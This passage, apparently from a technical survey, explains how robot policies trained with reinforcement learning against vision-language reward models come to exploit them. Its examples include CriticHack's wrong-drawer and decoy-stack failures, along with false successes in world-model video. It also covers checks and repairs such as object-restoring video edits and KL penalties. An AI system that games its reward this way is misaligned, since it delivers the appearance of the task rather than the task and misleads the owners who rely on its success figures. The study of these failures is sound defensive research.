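| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task, 10 successes against 2, is unlikely to be luck. The gap between RoboReward and the human is less certain, because with 20 trials each, a difference of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 29 points.

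Gemini's weak result fits the errors described earlier, such as full marks when a toy was apparently still hanging above the towel. But a low success rate alone does not prove that the agent exploited the reward, since the scores may have been too noisy to learn from in so few attempts.

DSRL probably also limits how a policy can exploit a learned reward. The original network still produces every movement, so the robot is mostly restricted to movements the network had already learned. This rules out many unusual exploits, but not familiar mistakes such as picking up the wrong object.

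### Robometer and the wrong object

Liang and colleagues saw this mistake when they compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model. They used DSRL to steer a frozen π0 policy on a Franka arm for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and then measured success over 20 trials. The first task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack on a cluttered table and put it on the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

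In this experiment, the reward models also determined when an attempt ended. An attempt ended as a success if Robometer gave a success probability above 0.6 or RoboReward gave its top score of 5, and otherwise ended after 240 steps. The robot received −1 at every step before success and 0 at success, plus the model's progress score (between 0 and 1). Ignoring the progress score and discounting, a failed attempt that ran to the time limit scored −240, whereas one that the model wrongly accepted after 80 steps scored about −80. The rewards therefore strongly favoured reaching a false success quickly.

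RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the robot moved an object other than the bowl. During training it produced 45 false positives and 6 true positives, so 88% of its success signals were wrong. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives.

The policy trained with RoboReward still improved, possibly because the robot made more correct attempts as well as more incorrect ones, and fewer that achieved nothing, as in the drawer example. The success rate does not show whether the robot also picked up the wrong object more often, which would resemble the result in *CriticHack*, where Luo and colleagues' robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

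The second task had two stages, in which the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot instead of in it. RoboReward often scored this as a 5, so the program changed the instruction to the lid stage. The penalty per step was smaller in that stage, so a false success also reduced the robot's penalties. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, it reached 70%.

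This is close to a textbook example of an agent learning to repeat a common near miss, but the comparison tested RoboReward under difficult conditions. Lee and colleagues designed it to score a whole attempt once, at the end, whereas Liang and colleagues applied it throughout the attempt, which gave it many chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 5% chance of wrongly declaring success at each check, and its errors were independent, 30 checks would produce at least one false success in 79% of failed attempts. Liang and colleagues also used the smaller, less accurate RoboReward model.

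All 18 of Robometer's success signals were correct, but with so few signals, the true share of false ones could still be as high as about 15%. The two models also judged different attempts, because each trained its own policy. In a separate test on 100 recorded attempts, a failure detector based on Robometer caught an average of 77% of failures across seven tasks, but only 54% when the task was folding a towel.

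### Demo2Reward: a score that rises without any successes

The nut-assembly policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* is an even clearer case. Its predicted reward rose, but the simulator's own check found no successes across five training runs. The policy had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg in the MetaWorld simulator. The training method, IBRL, trains a second policy alongside one cloned from demonstrations and takes whichever proposed action has the higher estimated return. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model that received the standard task description and judged success at every step.

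A test on three demonstrations suggests why. The researchers cut each demonstration off at every point and used the model to classify whether the task was complete. It classified 5.3% of the unfinished clips as complete, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. An unfinished attempt therefore received more reward on average than a finished one, so the reward did not favour completing the task. These figures come from successful demonstrations, and the error rates on the policy's own attempts may have been different.

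The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the reward model and leaves its weights unchanged. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the reward model misjudged. It proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it improves

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

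The small second weight makes avoiding false positives the main priority. But an instruction that rejects everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. The researchers therefore ran ten searches of 100 steps each and kept the best result. They used three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot. In simulation, the share of clips that the reward model accepted changed as follows:

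| Task | Unfinished clips, before | Unfinished clips, after | Finished clips, before | Finished clips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg (MetaWorld) | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

False positives disappeared in every case, though on two tasks the model also missed more real successes. The search had used the same demonstrations, so these results don't show how well the model works on new data. Every unfinished clip also came from an attempt that later succeeded, so the test could show whether a model predicts success too early, but not whether it accepts the wrong object.

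Some of the new instructions describe success sensibly, such as by requiring no visible gap between the nut and the peg. Others rely on odd cues. One, for pushing a mug under a coffee machine, requires a small green dot near the spout. Another, for closing a box, requires the robot to lift the closed box off the table, which the original task does not mention. These cues may help the model classify the demonstrations, but a policy could learn to produce them without doing the task.

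The policies nevertheless improved. In these experiments, the reward model gave one score at the end of each attempt, and the simulator measured real success. Over four MetaWorld tasks, each with ten training runs, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% compared with the other learned rewards. Training on the simulator's reward peaked at 60% to 80% success, so the tasks were difficult even with a perfect signal. No policy trained on RoboReward's scores solved any of them, despite RoboReward's good results on the WidowX arm.

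On a real Franka arm, the researchers trained a policy to put a lid on a pot, running each method three times. After about 100 attempts of up to 30 steps each, Demo2Reward matched a hand-written reward and had a success rate 20% higher than the unmodified model. The robot began each attempt holding the lid, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if the robot's hand reached a target position. This measure was itself a proxy, because an attempt could count as a success even if the lid slipped or tilted.

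### Training inside predicted video

Some developers avoid most practice in the real world by training the policy in a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given action. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to those. A reward model then scores the generated video.

The policy can now exploit errors in both the world model and the reward model. For example, the world model may generate video of the gripper closing around a banana that the real gripper would have missed. A reward model that labels this video a success has classified the images correctly, so improving the reward model would not remove the false success. The world model's errors also build up, because it bases each prediction on frames it generated earlier.

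In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks. They trained it with GRPO on generated video, after supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per task. The reward was a small classifier's yes-or-no prediction of success. They measured true success in the LIBERO simulator.

During training, the policy's success rate inside the world model could keep rising while its actual success rate lagged further behind. The policy may still have been improving, but success in generated video was a poor guide to actual success. Jiang and colleagues therefore paused training partway through, collected rollouts from the improved policy, and retrained the world model on them. The two success rates then moved closer together.

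They also compared adding data from the original policy with adding data from the improved one, which DeepMind's tower experiment did not do. With a world model trained on 1,500 rollouts from the original policy, average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more rollouts from the same policy raised it only to 77.5%, whereas adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from collecting data on the policy's new behaviour. This experiment concerns errors in predicted video, but the same reasoning supports collecting new labels for reward models as a policy changes.

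A second protection is to start some generated rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the critical moment, such as a grasp, so that the world model has fewer steps to predict before reaching it. Without this protection, average success on the same two groups fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, the full method raised success from 40.5% to 69.5%. On the long tasks it reached 35.8%, far below the 91.7% that Li and colleagues achieved by training directly in the simulator. But direct training limited to the same 2,500 simulator rollouts reached 14.6%, so training with the world model made better use of limited data. On real robots, with 30 trials per task, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper arm.

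*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks and to flow-based policies that use several cameras. It divided a long task into stages and began short generated rollouts at the start of each, with a separate reward for every stage. On a real robot, success in a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. Across six real-robot tasks, the average gain over supervised fine-tuning was 16.7%.

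Liang and colleagues used even shorter predictions. A world model called DreamZero generated several possible futures of 1.6 seconds each, with the actions leading to them, and Robometer ranked them. In a small experiment on a real robot, this raised the success rate from 20% to 70%.

Another approach keeps the generated rollouts but reduces the reward when the video looks unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a model to give each short piece of generated video a hallucination score $H$ from 0 to 1. Its training targets came from comparing generated videos with recordings of what actually happened after the same actions. They combined similarity of appearance, depth and motion with a measure of image quality. During reinforcement learning, the reward $R$ becomes

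$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R.$$

For a piece of video with a hallucination score of 0.8, $\alpha = 0.3$ reduces a reward of 1 to 0.76, and $\alpha = 1$ reduces it to 0.2. An apparent success therefore earns more in a reliable video than in a distorted one.

With Chen and colleagues' method, 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. Their own version of WoVR reached 60.9%, but they left out its retraining step so that every method used a fixed world model. They also chose $\alpha$ separately for each group of tasks, which may account for part of their method's 2.8-point lead. On a real G1 robot, their method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the policy before reinforcement learning and 29 for WoVR, but differences this small could be due to chance.

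The paper acknowledges that the hallucination score is also a learned proxy. The score should detect a video in which a cup melts into the table more easily than one in which the cup looks normal but would have slipped from a real gripper. A policy that finds actions leading to the second kind of video can still earn almost the full reward for a failure.

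## When success and wrong-object failures rise together

The success rate in Liang and colleagues' bowl experiment did not measure whether training on RoboReward's scores also made the robot move the wrong object more often. Luo and colleagues built CriticHack to measure this kind of side effect. They train a policy against a frozen reward model, then classify every rollout using the simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward model never receives. Each rollout is a success, a wrong-object failure (the robot performs the requested action on another object and fails the task) or some other failure.

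### The tasks and the training runs

In the first task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls it out more than 20 mm further and fails to open the middle one, the rollout counts as a wrong-object failure. In the second task, the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or almost the same red as the target, and stacking it instead counts as a wrong-object failure.

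For each task, Luo and colleagues used a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations of that task. Before reinforcement learning, the main drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. PPO then adjusted all 252 million weights of the denoising network. As in Flow-Noise, every denoising step added random noise so that PPO could compute probabilities. A training run had 40 batches of 126 rollouts, or 5,040 rollouts in total.

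The policy received one reward at the end of each rollout. In the main runs, this was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight frames. In the control runs, it was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Both sets of runs used the same starting policy, optimiser and number of rollouts, so a consistent difference between them must come from the reward.

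### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo and colleagues tested the starting policy and every trained policy on the same 512 random seeds. The average changes, in percentage points, were these:

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with penalties for time | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
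| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each of the five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, and no control run raised them by more than 4.1. Three more runs with each reward, on a different machine, gave similar results. Across all eight pairs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

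These figures leave out rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those rollouts count as successes. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from rollouts that also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 in the control runs. For an owner who wants only the middle drawer opened, the success rate therefore made the improvement look about twice as large as it was.

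The third row of the table uses the reward from Liang and colleagues' bowl experiment, which penalises the robot for every step until the success probability passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer rollouts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed 0.6 earlier when the robot opened the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. The robot was therefore penalised for about 60 fewer steps when it opened the wrong drawer.

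A second set of runs started from a policy already partly trained on both reward models. Training with Robometer again raised both rates, success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. For these runs, Luo and colleagues compared rollouts on the same seeds before and after training, 2,560 pairs in all. Of the rollouts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Switches between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. Most of the change came from the policy opening drawers competently where it had previously fumbled, though it sometimes opened the wrong one.

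The increase in wrong-object failures carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after control training. The 14-point gap between the two trained groups has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control, but these increases could be due to chance. All the reinforcement learning took place in simulation, so the experiment does not test what happens when a robot learns from a reward model's scores of real video.

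### Why two common checks missed it

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Both checks passed here.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure still looked good because only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures, and Robometer separated successes from the other 352 with an AUROC of 0.914:

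$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been 0.76.

The growth rule explains why the success rate rose. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the policy's overall average. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, compared with 0.32 over all rollouts. Successes and wrong-object failures could therefore both become more common as low-scoring failures became rarer.

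To find out why the wrong drawer scored so well, Luo and colleagues gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions:

| Instruction | Average score when the middle drawer was opened | Average score when the upper drawer was opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer but largely ignored which one. When the instruction named the top drawer, it ranked videos of the middle drawer opening above videos of the top one opening. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, scoring the middle drawer 4.91 on average and the top one 4.83.

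This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that Robometer produced no false positives in the bowl experiment and picked the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks. But the action or the kind of object is enough to distinguish many of those pairs. Robometer's training examples with mismatched instructions also came from pairing different tasks across the whole dataset, so they probably included few cases of the same action on a neighbouring, similar object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such cases to the training data.

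Other evaluations have found related errors, including in much newer models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that released a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's progress estimate rose to full, and GPT-6 Luna's also kept rising. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example in which RoboReward 8B scored a robot 5 out of 5 for putting an onion in a pot, although the robot had left the onion on the table and moved an egg. These are single cases, but *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models more systematically on 35 two-armed tasks. Models that could tell good outcomes from bad ones often made errors in finer judgements. Models trained to grade partial outcomes and individual steps were better at relating a video to the exact instruction, so the weakness does not seem inherent to the approach.

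### Predictions made before training

The stacking task gave Luo and colleagues a chance to predict results. Their starting policy had learned from demonstrations split evenly between stacking the target and stacking the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position on the table. When the two cubes swapped places, the policy mostly stacked the other cube. A decoy stack therefore took the place of a target stack, so the prediction depended on which of the two scored higher.

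With the near-red decoy, Robometer's scores depended more on where the robot picked up the cube than on which cube it stacked, and cubes taken from the lower position scored higher. When the decoy was in the lower position, stacking it scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. With the cubes swapped, the target scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only in the first arrangement.

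| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacked before training | Decoy stacked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the lower position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy in the upper position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the lower position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training on the simulator's own success signal removed the decoy stacks in the first arrangement too, so Robometer's scores had caused the increase. In the other two arrangements, the policies trained on Robometer reached success rates of 88% and 84%.

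In the third arrangement, the growth rule would have predicted more decoy stacks if it had been applied only to scenes with the near-red decoy. But Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy, about 0.17 from the same position, and the policy chose the same position for both colours. Training with the blue decoy therefore taught it to avoid the lower position, even when the decoy there was near-red. Similarly, in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, training on some problems changed the answers to others. To make the correct prediction, Luo and colleagues had to know which habits the policy shared between scenes. These may be much harder to work out for a policy that performs hundreds of tasks.

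### Runs in which success collapsed

A separate group of runs left the denoising network frozen. Training could only change how often the policy used each of 24 fixed sequences of starting noise, each of which leads to a somewhat different movement. On the drawer task, the two runs with GRPO and Robometer's score ended as follows, in 64 test rollouts each:

| | Success before | Success after | Wrong drawer before | Wrong drawer after | Success with the simulator's reward |
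|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 54 | 54 |
| Run 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 53 | 58 |

In the first run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while the robot's successes fell by two thirds. The fall in successes in the second run could be due to chance, but the increase in wrong-object failures could not. Three runs with PPO had a similar result. All these runs used the network of the policy that had already been trained on learned rewards, which may have made the wrong drawer easier to exploit.

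Success fell here because training concentrated on the few noise sequences with the highest scores, and most of those sequences opened the wrong drawer. This is a real case of the earlier drawer example with split scores. Among nearly 21,000 rollouts from the main experiments with the same starting policy, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

These GRPO runs included a KL penalty of 0.04 per nat towards the initial, uniform choice among the sequences. A policy that always used the same sequence would be only $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$ nats away and incur a penalty of 0.13, which is small compared with advantages that have a standard deviation of 1. Freezing the network didn't prevent the problem either, and it probably doesn't in DSRL.

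The outcome depended heavily on the combination of reward and task, so a reward model that is safe on one task can be exploitable on another. Luo and colleagues ran 20 such training runs with two reward models, Robometer and an older image-language model called LIV, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11. LIV caused no clear increase in any of its six drawer runs, but it did in all four of its stacking runs with a blue decoy. Robometer showed the reverse pattern, with an increase in every drawer run and none in the stacking runs with a blue decoy.

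The closed formula for KL-regularised training predicted these differences well. It used each run's increase in reward to predict the change in wrong-object failures, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes over 26 combinations of run and decoy. For the runs that changed the whole network, it predicted the direction of changes better than their size. For example, when a run started from the policy with earlier reward training, the formula predicted a gain in success of 4.1 points, but the actual gain was 8.4.

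### A check before optimisation

Since the growth rule needs only rollouts from the starting policy, Luo and colleagues turned it into a test that developers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the rollouts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

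On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the check compares the score for wrong-object failures with the average for all rollouts. Opening the wrong drawer scores 0.61, well above the average of 0.32, so the check raises a warning. For stacking, the check compares wrong-object failures with target stacks. It gave the right answer in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, and they made seven of those predictions before training. Robometer's scores of real video from the robot arm would also have produced a warning, since the starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all its rollouts averaged 0.10.

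The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator that records object positions can label the rollouts automatically, and on a real robot a person can label them from the videos.

It does require someone to think of the failure in advance, because nobody can compute an average for a category they have not defined. The starting policy must also make the mistake often enough to give a reliable average. A trick that the policy discovers only during training, like the false grasp in OpenAI's 2017 experiment, would be missed.

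Choosing the wrong comparison can also reverse the check's result. With the near-red decoy in the upper position, decoy stacks scored 0.52, below the target's 0.73 but above the overall average of 0.34. The drawer version of the check would have given a warning, but training removed every decoy stack. Developers who don't know which behaviours replace one another could run both comparisons and monitor the failure during training if the results differ.

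### Changing the reward

Training less does not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues measured the policies at several points in the runs that started with earlier reward training:

| Batches of training | KL divergence per decision (nats) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
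| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures increased from the start, so stopping early would have reduced them only by giving up successes as well. Distance didn't distinguish good rewards from bad ones either. The Robometer runs ended 2.46 nats per decision away from the policy without earlier reward training, and the control runs ended 2.33 away, but the two had very different numbers of wrong-object failures. These distances cover all the denoising steps and would add up to more than 150 nats over a rollout's 75 decisions. They therefore aren't comparable with the few nats in the earlier drawer calculation, which counted only changes in the final outcome.

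Luo and colleagues tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this didn't help. Robometer gave the middle drawer a higher score under the wrong instruction, so the subtraction ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

Training a separate classifier did work. Luo and colleagues fitted a small model, called a verifier, to 384 drawer rollouts with success labels from the simulator. Many rollouts came from policies already optimised against a reward, so the data included failures that such training tends to produce. The verifier's average score for wrong-object failures was 0.05, below its overall average of 0.12. In six runs with the verifier as the only reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the verifier's output by Robometer's gave almost the same results, so Robometer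 added nothing useful on this task.

Their main repair edits the video to undo whatever the robot did to objects that the instruction doesn't name, and it needs no outcome labels. After each rollout, a program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every unnamed object to its initial position, and renders the image again. The robot and the named objects stay as they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the edited video shows the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed, so the score is low.

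On the drawer task, this reduced the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Three training runs with the edited frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as in the control runs. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, the decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often.

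Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. They also tested a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so this rule withheld nearly all the deserved rewards. Training on it cut successes from 88 to 25.

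The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit its state, and a reliable list of the objects named in each instruction. It can't be applied directly to a robot learning in a real kitchen, because putting a drawer back in a recorded scene would mean generating new images. It also prevents the reward from reflecting side effects. A robot that opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass on the way would receive the full reward, because the program would stand the glass up again in the video that Robometer scores.

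### Would a large VLA behave the same way?

CriticHack covers only two tasks, with policies trained for one task each, and its robot trials cover only the drawer. The policies were small, which let Luo and colleagues repeat every experiment several times but also made the problem more likely to appear. The starting policy without earlier reward training failed in most rollouts and already opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one. A large VLA that rarely chooses the wrong object would have far fewer such errors for training to amplify. But VLAs often work in cluttered scenes with many similar objects, and PPO can improve their movements without improving how well they follow instructions.

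Experiments with π0 show that Robometer can help or harm a large VLA, although they did not count wrong-object failures separately. On the bowl task, π0 improved greatly. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) steered π0 with DSRL on three other tasks, combining Robometer's progress score with a person's judgement of whether each attempt succeeded. On a cup-stacking task, success fell from 45% to 5% over 20 trials per policy. In one recorded attempt, Robometer scored progress at about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Unlike the failure on the drawer task, this fall in performance would have been caught by checking the success rate.

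Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then adapted Robometer with a few examples of failure per task. They compared four sources: failures produced by a person guiding the arm, π0's own attempts, videos of people failing at the task by hand, and simulated failures. Average success over the three tasks was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best result, but the sources that were easier to collect came close with only ten examples per task. Scores on recorded attempts only loosely predicted the results of training, so even an adapted reward model needs to be tested on the policy that learns from it.

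## KL penalties as protection against forgetting

Besides changing the reward, developers can limit how far fine-tuning moves a policy from the pretrained one, usually with a KL penalty. This might keep the policy away from behaviour that the reward model scores incorrectly. It might also preserve skills from pretraining that don't yet earn reward, and the best-known experiments on embodied agents concern this second use.

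### Penalties and budgets

A KL penalty can go into the reward or into the loss. In the reward version, each step's reward $r_t$ becomes

$$r_t - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, the subtracted terms add up to $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the whole rollout. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic learns to predict it, so PPO also discourages actions that lead to situations where the policy will later diverge.

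In the loss version, the reward is unchanged, and training minimises the usual loss plus $\beta$ times the average divergence over the observations in the batch. This pulls the policy back towards the reference policy on each of those observations, but doesn't discourage earlier actions for leading to observations where the two policies differ.

Training with a fixed budget instead maximises the reward subject to a limit, $\mathrm{KL} \le K$. With a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. If developers replace a reward from 0 to 1 with a grade from 1 to 5, and training doesn't rescale it, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy only a quarter as much relative to the reward. This change doesn't affect a budget of 3 nats, because the limit applies to the divergence alone.

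Protection against forgetting also depends on the reference policy used to measure the KL divergence. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) describes the constraint behind PPO, in which each update maximises the expected advantage within a limited KL divergence from the current policy. PPO replaces this limit with clipping. Both restrict the size of each update, but not the total distance from the pretrained policy.

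### What each direction of KL punishes

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ averages over what the new policy does, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ over what the reference policy does. Suppose that fine-tuning either makes a robot almost stop using a movement it used to make, or makes it adopt one that was very rare:

| Change in how often the robot uses a movement | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
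|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| From 0.1% to 30% | 1.46 | 0.35 |

With the new policy first in the KL divergence, the penalty for adopting the rare movement is nearly fifteen times the penalty for dropping the familiar one. Even dropping the familiar movement completely would incur a penalty of only 0.11 nats. This order puts more of the penalty on behaviour that pretraining made unlikely. With the reference policy first, the penalty for dropping a movement grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so that order is better suited to preventing forgetting.

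In practice, KL penalties of either order usually compare the policies only in situations that the new policy reaches. If a robot stops reaching the cupboard, the penalty no longer directly discourages forgetting how to open it.

### From steps to rollouts

If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per step, it adds up to 3 nats over a 300-step rollout. That is enough for a behaviour that occurs in 5% of the reference policy's rollouts to occur in all of the fine-tuned policy's rollouts, since $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$. Over a ten-step task, the same average adds up to 0.1 nats, which could raise the behaviour's frequency from 5% to at most about 17%.

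The figure also depends on what counts as a step. A policy that outputs chunks of ten actions makes only 30 decisions in 300 steps, so 0.01 nats per decision would add up to 0.3 nats.

### Measuring the distance for flow and diffusion policies

Flow policies don't output the probabilities that the KL formula needs. If developers add random noise during denoising, as in Flow-Noise, each denoising step has a normal distribution with a known mean. When both policies use the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence at that step is

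$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the means are 0.05 apart and $\sigma = 0.1$, the KL divergence for one denoising step is 0.125 nats. Halving $\sigma$ raises it to 0.5 nats, although neither network's predicted movements have changed. Without added noise, any difference between the means makes the divergence infinite. Summing the divergence over the denoising steps can also overstate the change in the robot's behaviour, because different denoising sequences can end in the same action.

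An alternative is to penalise the squared difference between the two networks' predicted directions, without dividing by the noise. *UniGRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on a flow model that generates images. With the KL penalty on the denoising steps, grid-like artefacts appeared by step 250, even though the penalty was strong enough to reduce the training reward considerably. With the squared difference, training stayed stable and the images looked realistic. This suggests the choice of measure can matter as much as the size of the coefficient, but the experiment did not involve robots.

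### VPT: keeping skills until they are needed

OpenAI's agent VPT plays Minecraft with a simulated keyboard and mouse. It first learned by behaviour cloning from about 70,000 hours of online video. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes fine-tuning a 248-million-parameter version to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a skilled player more than twenty. The player must gather wood, make tools, mine and smelt iron, and find diamonds, in roughly that order.

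The hand-written reward gave the agent 1/8 for each of the first eight logs, 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for every diamond pickaxe. The game tracked the items, so there was no reward model to exploit.

The team was concerned about forgetting. VPT had seen people smelt iron during pretraining, but it could not earn anything for smelting until it had learned all the earlier steps. By then, hundreds of thousands of updates to the same network might have erased the skill. The team therefore added a penalty to the loss,

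$$\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pretrained}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

with $\rho = 0.2$ at first, multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration, so that it halved about every 1,400 iterations. A high coefficient kept the agent from optimising the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills, so the team started high and let the penalty fade.

The penalty replaced the entropy bonus, a common term in the training objective that encourages random actions. Random key presses almost never produce a pickaxe, so when the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, it explores much better by imitating the pretrained policy.

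With the penalty, the best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same ten minutes did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of attempts. Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 episodes and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The team concluded that it had probably lost the later skills while learning the early ones.

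However, the two runs also used different learning rates. At the standard rate, the agent without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs, so the team tried five rates and used the best, which was about a seventh of the standard one. They suspect that the penalty also prevented overly large changes early on, when the critic was still untrained. Some of its benefit may have come from this steadier training. The comparison also rests on a single run of each kind.

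### The OpenVLA experiment

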